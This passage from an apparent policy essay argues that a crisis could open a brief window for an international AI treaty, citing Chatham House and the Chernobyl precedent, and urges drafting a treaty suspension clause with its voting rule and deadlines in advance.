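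Negotiators may also have very little time. Chatham House (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and that a crisis could provide a narrow opening. It cites the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to agreement on international nuclear safety norms. Governments that hurry to sign an AI treaty after a disaster will probably start from whatever text is available. They could accept a unanimity rule with as little debate as the EU's members did in 1996, this time because they were too rushed to consider an alternative. Someone therefore needs to draft the suspension clause, with its voting rule and deadlines, before a crisis.
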